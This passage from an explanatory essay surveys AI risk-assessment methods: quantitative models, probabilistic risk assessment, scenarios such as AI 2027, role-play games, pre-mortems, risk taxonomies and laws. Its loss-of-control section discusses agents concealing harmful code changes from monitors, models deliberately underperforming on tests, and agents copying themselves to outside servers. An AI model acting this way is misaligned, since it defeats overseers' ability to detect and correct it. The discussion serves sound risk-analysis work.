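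mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely ransom without AI is $1 million, but it could be anywhere from nothing to $20 million. The mean is (0 + 4 × 1 + 20) ÷ 6, or $4 million. If the estimate with AI has the same most likely value but ranges only from nothing to $2 million, the mean falls to $1 million. AI then appears to have cut the mean ransom by three-quarters, but only because the estimator thought less about unusually large ransoms.

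The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. That is sensible, but publishing the numbers made these problems easier to find. If they had only concluded that AI "may moderately affect" state espionage, readers would have had no reason to ask why the estimate had gone down.

### Pathways that nobody listed

In the hospital example, all the attackers start by getting into the hospital's network. Suppose some of them could instead tamper with software that a supplier installs in many hospitals, and that this leads to four more successful attacks a year. This would raise the true expected loss from $30 million to $50 million. But if nobody has listed this route, the analyst counts it as zero and still reports $30 million.

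A wide uncertainty range around the $30 million would not solve the problem, because the range reflects only the experts' doubts about the figures they were asked for, such as the chance of taking over an administrator's account. Nobody asked them about the supplier, so the total would still be too low even if their answers were perfectly calibrated.

Statisticians can allow for missing routes with a "leak" term, an extra probability that the event happens in some way the model does not include. Through the listed steps alone, each attempt has a 2% chance of success (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1). Adding a leak of 0.5% raises that chance to about 2.5% (1 − 0.98 × 0.995) and the expected loss from $30 million to about $37 million. Murray and colleagues recognise the importance of the leak term but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. A better value would be hard to choose, since the analyst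 would have to estimate how often attackers succeed by unknown means. Even so, including a rough leak term would remind readers that the list might be incomplete.

Analysts can also leave out whole scenarios. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in their example, and could model only a few in detail. They acknowledge that they favoured attacks that were common in the past, and so may have missed new ones, such as AI agents using AI-driven worms against self-driving cars. They consider this acceptable for a forecast covering the next 12 months, but it would be much harder to justify for unprecedented catastrophes.

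### Generating hazards before estimating them

**Probabilistic risk assessment** (PRA) combines a systematic search for hazards with estimates of how likely and how severe their consequences are. It rose to prominence in the American space programme during the Apollo missions, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of sequences of events that would damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method needs changing for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

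Their method has analysts go through four aspects of the system and ask what harm each could cause or make possible:

| Aspect | Meaning | In the example system |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Finding flaws in software |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about | How hospital networks work |
| Affordances | The tools, connections and surroundings that let it act | Browsing the web and running code |
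| Impact domains | Where the harm would occur | Patients' health |

Each aspect divides into groups, then into more specific aspects, clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. The analyst examines the aspects in three ways. One is bottleneck analysis, in which the analyst imagines raising one aspect to the highest plausible level for the system while everything else stays fixed. For instance, customers might let the model change any record in their databases while its hacking skill stays the same. The analyst then asks what new kinds of harm become possible and how much permission they would require.

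The analyst also considers both competence and incompetence. A model can cause harm by succeeding at something people don't want, by failing at something they do want, or by doing both at once. When the honest customer asked it to tidy up a database, the model was competent enough to write and run the code, but not competent enough to realise that another department needed the records. Finally, the analyst considers how aspects might interact, such as what a persuasive model could do if it also had access to customers' email.

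Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. So they ask for estimates in broad bands, typically spanning a factor of ten, rather than exact probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto's team suggests multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is 0.0009, which falls between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. If the analyst is wrong about misuse by a factor of two, the result is still in or near this band. The formula fits accidents less well. Nobody misused the model that deleted the records, for example, so an analyst would have to replace misuse with some kind of failure.

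SaferAI's method produces a detailed account of a few attacks, whereas this one covers a much wider range of scenarios. Murray and colleagues call it systematic but worry that it could generate an overwhelming number of them. An analyst could combine the two methods by going through the four aspects to choose scenarios, then using SaferAI's steps to estimate the most serious ones. There would still be gaps, because the more detailed levels of the list contain only examples. Wisakanto and colleagues expect analysts to add their own hazards and acknowledge that nobody could list every way AI might cause harm.

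### Whether anyone can quantify loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe that their method also applies to loss of control, because there too an actor causes measurable harm through a sequence of steps. They have not tested this, and they note that it would be impossible to compare the risk with that in a world without AI. Carlucci and colleagues disagree that the method applies. They considered quantitative modelling for their study of AI agents at a frontier developer but rejected it, arguing that there is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, no past catastrophe to learn from, and no reliable measure of what models tend to do. The two groups are connected, as Carlucci's colleague Jakub Kryś works at SaferAI and contributed to its cyber study.

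The lack of an agreed set of steps is the easiest problem to work on. Cyberattack analysts can use ATT&CK because others have spent years recording real attacks. Nothing similar exists for loss of control, but researchers can propose sequences of steps and argue about them, as Carlsmith did by dividing one catastrophe into six claims. Chin maps pathways to catastrophe as flowcharts without numbers, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The distinction is useful because an event tree needs an initiating event. An AI agent copying itself to an outside server is one, but there may be no such event if people slowly stop checking an agent's work, as in the example of drifting safeguards.

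The lack of past catastrophes is a bigger problem. If AI agents had been in wide use for three years without a catastrophe, an annual probability as high as 63% would still be compatible with the record at the usual 95% level, because (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI models have no equivalent parts. Smaller incidents could help estimate how often the early steps happen, such as agents getting around restrictions, but not how often those steps end in disaster.

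The strongest objection to putting numbers on each step is that we lack reliable measures of a model's tendencies. Suppose a company's agents make a million changes to its software each year. Automated monitoring misses 10% of harmful changes, and human reviewers miss 5% of those, so 0.5% of harmful changes get through. The company can estimate these rates by planting harmful changes and seeing how many it catches. But it also needs to know how often the agents would make a harmful change on purpose. A harmful change would get through about once every 200,000 years if that rate is one in a billion, but once every two years if it is one in 10,000.

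A defender of quantification would say that the exercise was still worthwhile because it shows that two people who disagree about the risk may agree about the monitoring and differ only in how often they expect agents to attempt harm. Halving the share of harmful changes that reviewers miss would halve the risk by either person's estimate. Murray and colleagues also argue that a field learns by making predictions that can turn out to be wrong, and a predicted tenfold increase in losses is much easier to disprove than a claim that the risk will rise "significantly".

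This defence works as long as the agents don't try to hide their harmful changes. An agent that knew the weaknesses of the monitoring and review could get almost all of its changes through, up to 200 times as many as the company's tests had indicated. The measured rates therefore depend on the agents' tendency to hide harmful changes, which nobody can quantify. Murray and colleagues make a related point about their own models, which is that if AI systems deliberately perform badly on tests, analysts will underestimate every risk that relies on the results, and uncertainty about this would outweigh all the other factors.

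For now, it seems better to give rough numbers for individual steps in a loss-of-control scenario than to multiply them into a single probability. A developer could publish the share of planted changes that its checks catch, and give an honest range for how often its models might try to cause harm. Outsiders could then debate that range. If they saw only a single figure for the chance of catastrophe, they couldn't tell how much it depended on that range.

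## Writing and acting out possible futures

A company that slowly stops checking its agents' work usually has a reason, such as a rival that releases new models faster. The rival is missing from the company's control structure and fault trees because analysts draw those around things the company controls. Some researchers think the largest risks from AI arise outside such diagrams, between companies, states and markets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes competitive deployment and interactions between deployed systems among the ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe, and argues that a single "rogue AI" cannot represent them all. Risks that come from complex interactions of economic, political and social forces are called **structural risks**.

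Suppose a rival of the example system's developer sells a similar model with weaker filters at half the price. Customers start to leave, so the developer relaxes its own filters to reduce false alarms. Hospitals connect both models to their networks because their insurers offer a discount for automated defences. A government afraid of falling behind another country postpones a law on safety testing. Each of these decisions makes sense given the others, but together they leave hospitals more exposed. An STPA analyst could add the government to the control structure, but rivals don't send each other commands or feedback, so the diagram has no arrow for the pressure between them.

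Writing or acting out a story is useful because somebody has to decide what each actor does next. An analyst can list "competitive pressure" as a risk source without asking who would relax which safeguard, or when.

### Four ways to run the exercise

In an **exploratory scenario**, analysts start from the present and reason forwards. They choose a few important uncertainties, give each two extreme values, write a story for each combination that seems worth considering, and search the stories for risks. Koessler and Schuett recommend this kind of scenario analysis to AI companies because it focuses on future developments.

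*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) builds its scenarios from six either-or questions and uses three of them for each class of crisis. For cyber crises, the three are whether anyone intends the outcome, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether a human approves the decisive action. The answers combine into up to eight scenarios. An analyst who began with an attacker would be unlikely to think of the one in which nobody intends harm, many people have the capability, and no human approves the action. For the example system, this might mean that thousands of small firms let the model install software updates by itself, and the same mistake reaches all of them in one night.

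**Backcasting** begins with a future that people want and works backwards through what has to happen first. John Robinson named the method in a 1982 paper on energy policy. The goal for the example system might be that by 2030, hospitals use AI to repair flaws before attackers find them. By 2029, hospitals would have to be able to install a repair within a day. That would require regulators to allow automatic changes to medical software by 2028, and somebody to agree to pay in 2027. Each milestone that nobody is working towards is a risk. Developers also reason backwards when they write threat scenarios, but they start from a disaster, so they are less likely to notice harm caused by a failure to do something useful.

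In a **role-play exercise**, participants play governments, companies or other actors. The organisers give each team goals, resources and some private information. The teams choose their actions, a facilitator decides the results, and the next turn begins. Nobody writes the plot in advance, so the participants can surprise the organisers as well as each other.

In a **pre-mortem**, the leader tells the group that the plan has already failed badly. Participants spend a few minutes alone writing down why, then take turns reading out one reason each until they have no more. The group then decides which problems to fix. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, thought it made people more willing to raise doubts, because the exercise rewards them for finding problems with a plan that their colleagues support.

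### *AI 2027* and its grades

The best-known written scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and other colleagues in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents to speed up its own research and stay ahead of its American competitors and a Chinese company, DeepCent. During 2027, its systems fully automate programming and then become superintelligent. OpenBrain's safety researchers cannot tell whether their model is honest or has only learned to be honest about things they can check.

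In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even if any particular one is unlikely.

Kokotajlo had tried this before, in a 2021 post about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds that post remarkably accurate, with some exceptions. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had expected.

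Because *AI 2027* contains many dates and figures, its authors could check them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first part of the story with what happened:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
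| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors | The lead among American companies was 0 to 2 months |

The authors estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. To get the 65%, they averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the 65% pace continued, the story's rapid rise to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

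They graded their own work, but published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet. They acknowledge that some of the story was already true when they published it, such as the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules.

The grades are evidence about how well the team forecast the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about how well the story identified risks. To test that, someone would list the harms in the story, check which of them happened, and see whether other lists had missed those. Some of the most important harms would be hard to check. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong points out that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong.

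### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-play game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three main facilitators learned from 43 sessions, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

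Two teams play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team divides its research effort between AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, such as negotiating a treaty or stealing a competitor's work. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep their own secret. The facilitator then announces the results. If more than one team builds the most advanced kind of AI, each rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe.

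The dice show how a risk can arise between companies. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe. The chance that all the systems are safe is 64% if two teams finish and 51% if three do. A developer that assessed only its own model would still report 80%.

Some storylines recurred across games. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams repeatedly stole model weights or research secrets. In one example, a company signed a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. Governments reacted slowly, and the agreements they negotiated under time pressure near the end often broke down. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between actors who had strong reasons to compete.

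The rules encourage some of these results, so not all of them are discoveries. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments act early, and "cyber power" is one of four resources that teams can use, so racing and hacking are partly assumptions of the game. Governments also sometimes took strong action on safety early in a game and then moved on to other goals, which is more informative because no rule required it. An analyst could use this result to identify the specific risk that a regulator's budget and political support fade a few years after its first law.

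Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included some participants with expert knowledge, which made the play more realistic, but most groups came through word of mouth and were already interested in AI risk. Players with different backgrounds might have made different choices.

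The designers also tried adding teams that neither developed nor directly governed advanced AI, but found that these teams had little to do and seldom affected the outcome. Leaving them out makes sense in a game about a race, but it means that nobody plays the hospitals or their insurers, whose decisions made matters worse in the story about the cheaper rival.

### A pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism

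*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how such an attack might happen and which earlier mistakes could contribute to it. It is a written study based on published evidence, not the group exercise that Klein described. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper says he and his colleagues count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. They chose these thresholds because some laws on frontier AI use similar ones.

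The paper considers mistakes by developers, governments and distributors, which include the websites where people download models. A developer drawing its own control structure could easily leave out distributors because it has no authority over what they host, but they matter a great deal once a model's weights are public.

The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. In the interview, Casper predicts that the harm will probably come through one of those three routes, which are already the main concerns of developers and government institutes. He also predicts that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a poorly protected closed-weight model, which people can reach only through its developer. He thinks a developer that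 combines all the best safeguards can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse, whereas open models have fewer reliable protections.

Writing such predictions down before an attack makes it harder to ignore the ones that turn out to be wrong. Casper's second expectation, for example, would be wrong if the attackers turned out to have used a well-protected closed model. Casper also hopes the work will lead to a better-informed discussion after an attack, so that governments can prevent a second one. But predictions about how the first attack will happen cannot be checked until there is one, and a single attack would be a very small sample.

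A pre-mortem also cannot show that the disaster is likely, because it starts by assuming it. Casper believes that a major event will eventually happen, and says there may be credible risks within months or a year or two. He bases this on trends in what models can do and how quickly those abilities spread, and the claim needs evidence separate from the pre-mortem. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, is more sceptical. It argues that many of the expected threats are still hypothetical and based more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use. It adds that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Open-weight models are already cheap and accessible, so much of this disagreement is about whether they are reliable enough for someone with little expertise.

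### Whether certainty produces more causes

Advocates of the pre-mortem often cite a 1989 study in which Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain invented events. The researchers varied whether the event was in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons for events they were told were certain, and more of those reasons were specific actions. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. So the leader of a pre-mortem should insist that the failure is certain, and need not worry much about when it is set.

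In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that the study had found a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes. That claim goes too far, because the events were invented and had no true causes to compare the answers with. The researchers could count reasons but could not measure precision or recall. Suppose a group would normally list ten causes, six of them real, and a pre-mortem leads it to list 13. If the three extra causes are all real, precision rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and recall also improves. If none of them is real, precision falls to 0.46 and recall stays the same.

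In a later test in 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. This drop in confidence could be useful in a company where everyone wants to release a model on time. However, people can lose confidence in a plan without finding what is wrong with it, even when the plan is good.

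The evidence justifies spending an hour on a pre-mortem, since the exercise takes little effort and analysts can discard bad suggestions later, but it does not show that the group will find most of the hazards.

### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

The more detail a story contains, the less likely it is to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has ten details, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the **conjunction fallacy** in 1983.

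One of their experiments involved 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

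This is a serious problem for anyone who uses scenarios to set priorities. A developer's managers might read a gripping account of a model escaping from its servers and a dull note that agents' permissions are growing, and spend the whole budget on preventing escape. Expertise may not protect them, since the people in the experiment were professional forecasters.

Defenders reply that scenarios are for finding risks, which other people should rank later. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for doing this. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then use a summary of the results. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, under a federal programme that has asked them to estimate their losses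 from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past events leaves the last two groups out of the total, much as the estimate for the hospitals left out attacks through a supplier. Each new scenario moves an event out of the unimagined group, so an underwriter can at least consider it. Carpenter and colleagues support the procedure with a mathematical model in which catastrophes occur at random and each causes a random loss, but they have not shown that real teams would imagine the right events.

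They also disagree, in effect, with the usual lesson from the conjunction fallacy. They want the stories to describe causes and safeguards in detail, partly because this can restrain pessimism. An underwriter who sees every step an attack requires may notice that one of them is nearly impossible. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the extra detail raised people's estimates, but it supplied a cause without listing the obstacles. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving some underwriters the full story and others a one-sentence version of the same event.

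Separating the writers from the underwriters only partly solves the problem, because somebody still has to choose which stories to write and pass on. Analysts can reduce the problem further by identifying the weakness behind each story before anyone estimates a probability. In the story about the faulty update, the weakness might be that nobody can quickly withdraw a change the model has made. The developer can test for that weakness this week and fix it, whether or not it believes that thousands of firms will ever fail on the same night.

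## Whether to look for a few severe harms or the whole range

Analysts don't have time to write a story about every possible future or analyse every loss a system could cause, so they have to choose which harms to look for before they apply any of the methods described so far. The largest developers concentrate on a short list of catastrophes, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Their critics want the search to include slower and more ordinary harms, because analysts never get to estimate a risk they excluded at the start.

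The example system could easily cause a harm of the second kind. Suppose some employers use the model to sort job applications, including 2 million a year from older people. It rejects one in 100 of these because of the applicant's age, so 20,000 people a year lose a chance at a job. No attacker is involved, no single rejection is a disaster, and most applicants never learn that their age was the reason.

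### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends special treatment for risks that are net new, severe, credible, and either instantaneous or potentially irreversible. These criteria are almost the same as Meta's. Every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

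The best argument for concentrating on a few severe harms is that some of them happen too fast to correct. Overlooking a hazard allows roughly as much harm as it does before somebody notices and fixes it. If a fault in the model costs customers $2 million a week and the developer takes five weeks to find and fix it, overlooking the fault costs $10 million. An attack that does $50 billion of damage in a day, before anyone notices the mistake, costs 5,000 times as much. Even if the attack were 1,000 times less likely than the fault, its expected cost would be five times higher.

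The Forum adds that countries generally agree about the danger of weapons of mass destruction, whereas views of many other AI risks differ between cultures. The thresholds and technical tests that developers have borrowed from safety engineering also suit severe risks. Many developers have separate policies for a broader range of risks, so the Forum regards the short list as an extra layer for cases that might justify stopping a release. Some developers also look for new risks that might belong on the list by studying how people use their models or by consulting experts in other fields.

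### Harms that drop out early

The same reasoning can count against a short list. A slow harm is tolerable only if people notice it in time, and they are less likely to notice one they aren't looking for. If nobody notices the age bias for eight years, it will have affected 160,000 people.

The threshold for severe harm is also partly arbitrary. OpenAI's two definitions of it differ, and the Forum cites another from the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

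*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) uses the term **orphan risks** for important risks that a company's safety process is not organised to address. Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Four filters seemed to determine which risks remained in the frameworks the companies wrote for themselves: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much addressing it would weaken the company's competitive position.

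The main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated persuasion on its own scale from low to critical, as it did for cybersecurity. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm, and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI covered much of the same risk again, as "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. Maynard finds little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime, but regulators had begun to influence which risks OpenAI listed.

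OpenAI could reply that it never stopped dealing with persuasion. Maynard accepts that its internal responses were real, but points out that they came with no published thresholds or advance commitments, so outsiders had little to hold the company to. The four filters are only tendencies, since Google DeepMind included manipulation in its framework. The paper is a preprint that Maynard rewrote from a draft by Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies compared. It would therefore be useful for someone else to repeat the work. The history of persuasion is good evidence that the list depends on who writes it, but much weaker evidence that manipulation is as dangerous as the risks that stayed on the list.

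Developers can also miss harms by focusing on what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues found in their review that company frameworks treat deployment context less systematically than capabilities. They warn that this can hide the effect of how people configure a model, access it and connect it to other software. They add that capability thresholds don't suit risks that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. As with the sepsis warning, much depends on whether people can overrule the software. The biased model will do far more damage if the employer lets it send rejections automatically than if a recruiter reads every application.

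### How researchers build a list of everything

A **risk taxonomy** is a scheme for sorting risks into categories. Some researchers start with a few questions whose answers cover every possibility, so that in principle every risk in scope has a category. *TASRA* (2023), for example, sorts large-scale risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. An analyst using such a scheme can still think of one example for a category, move on, and miss a worse one.

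Other researchers collect existing lists. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the largest collection, a **risk repository**, which is a database of risks from many sources. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it. The March 2026 version of the database covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

They began with 17,288 records from searches and expert suggestions. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions which records were most likely to be relevant. They stopped once the software had gone 50 records without finding anything useful and several other conditions were met, which left 9,343 records unscreened. From this search they kept 43 documents. Experts later suggested 122 more, of which 31 qualified. (The MIT AI Risk Repository website still gives a total of 65 documents,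 which appears to leave out the nine that its maintainers added in December 2025.)

The researchers then copied out each document's risks, keeping the original authors' wording. To sort them, they took an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the risks into it, changed the categories when some did not fit, and repeated the process until the categories were stable. They did this twice. One taxonomy covers causes: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. The other sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Three cases from the example system might look like this:

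| Case | Cause | Intentional? | Timing | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to attack a hospital | Human | Yes | After release | Malicious actors and misuse |
| The model deletes another department's records | AI | No | After release | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| The model rejects too many older applicants | AI | No | After release | Discrimination and toxicity |

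The other four domains are privacy and security, misinformation, human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Across the repository, 62% of the risks occur after release and 13% before it. The sources attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest unclear or due to both.

Many of the repository's 1,725 entries overlap, because it lists broad categories alongside their own subcategories and many sources describe the same problem in different words. The researchers could not sort 219 entries by domain, because those entries lacked detail or were not really risks. The repository also gives no likelihoods or severities, so an analyst can't use it alone to decide which risks matter most. It works better as a reminder of which risks to consider. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist during design reviews, and a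 team that did so for the example system would have had to consider discrimination.

### What it means to cover eight categories out of 24

The average document in the repository covers eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. The researchers shaped the subdomains to fit the risks in these documents, so the average measures how far the lists differ from one another and doesn't show that the average list misses two-thirds of the risks from AI.

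Suppose there are six real kinds of risk and three lists. The first names cyberattacks and privacy, the second privacy and discrimination, and the third discrimination and cyberattacks. Together they name three kinds of risk, and each list covers two of those three, or 67%. If all three lists had named only cyberattacks and privacy, each would cover 100% of the combined list. The average share would be higher because the lists agreed more, even though together they named only two of the six real risks instead of three.

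The share also depends on how the researchers divided the categories, and some documents were narrow for good reasons. The combined list has gaps too, because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English or that dealt with a single sector or type of risk. A hazard known only to specialists in medical diagnosis, for example, could be missing from all 74 they included.

Only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. The count doesn't show whether these risks are rare in the lists because they are new, because other authors considered them unimportant, or because those authors didn't think of them.

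### How severe experts think the other risks are

In late 2025, several of the same researchers asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and can revise their answers over several rounds. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

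The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
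| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The estimates for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with the new measures. If these estimates are roughly right, a list limited to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour omits several risks that are about as likely to become catastrophes as the ones it includes.

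There are good reasons not to take the estimates at face value. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Experts rated only the risks within their own expertise, so the people rating each risk may have been those already worried about it. The scale also treats $100 billion in losses as equal to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, which is far less than governments normally spend to prevent one. An expert could therefore rate unemployment as potentially catastrophic because of its economic cost, without expecting close to a million deaths.

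But the Forum's severity criterion also includes economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. A slow economic harm could therefore meet it and fail only the last criterion, because it was neither instantaneous nor irreversible. Power centralisation might meet even the last criterion. One expert described it as self-reinforcing and difficult to reverse, since the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Developers who leave it out need to do more than point out that it is slow; they need to explain why they think people could reverse it, or why there is no credible path to severe harm.

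### Incidents that people report

The survey could only rank categories that somebody had already written down. Incident databases start from events instead. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Researchers have also built taxonomies from such records. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes one based on 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and another based on 135 involving chatbots. Participants in a workshop on catastrophes would probably not suggest a model going beyond its task and deleting a customer's records, but an analyst might find several such cases in a database.

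The analyst still can't use the number of reports to judge how common a harm is. Suppose that in one year the example system contributes to ten hospital outages and 20,000 unfair rejections. Journalists cover eight of the outages, and somebody reports one in 10,000 of the rejections. The database then contains eight outages and two rejections, although there were 2,000 times as many rejections as outages. The outages may well deserve more attention because each one is worse, but the analyst can't weigh that against the true number of rejections, which isn't in the database.

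Voluntary reporting undercounts slow and diffuse harms the most, because the victims often don't know they were harmed. A developer could get a much better estimate by auditing a random sample of the model's decisions, since an audit doesn't rely on anyone to complain. If the model unfairly rejected one in 100 applications from older people, auditors who checked 5,000 of those applications would expect to find about 50 unfair rejections.

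### What the law requires developers to look for

European and Californian law differ on how widely a developer must search for risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches.

The voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act combines a short list with an open-ended search. The developer must always consider four named risks (CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation), but it must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The code's suggested candidates include risks to mental health, the environment and democratic processes. Under this duty, a developer would have reason to consider age discrimination in hiring. It might then discard the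 risk because much simpler software can discriminate too, and a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

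- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law contains no general duty to look for other kinds of risk. Its single-incident rule excludes the biased rejections, however many people they affect. The law's definition may also exclude some attacks that developers already track. If five criminals closely directed the model throughout an attack on forty hospitals, the developer could argue that the definition did not apply because the attack had human oversight. The compulsory incident reports also concentrate on severe failures, so they would do little to correct the skew in voluntary databases.

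The EU's order of work seems better. Writing down a candidate risk and the reason for rejecting it takes a few minutes, and the developer can still spend nearly all of its testing budget on the worst risks. Outsiders with access to the rejected candidates can also challenge the reasons, which they can't do if nobody recorded the risk.

### Evidence that a list is too short

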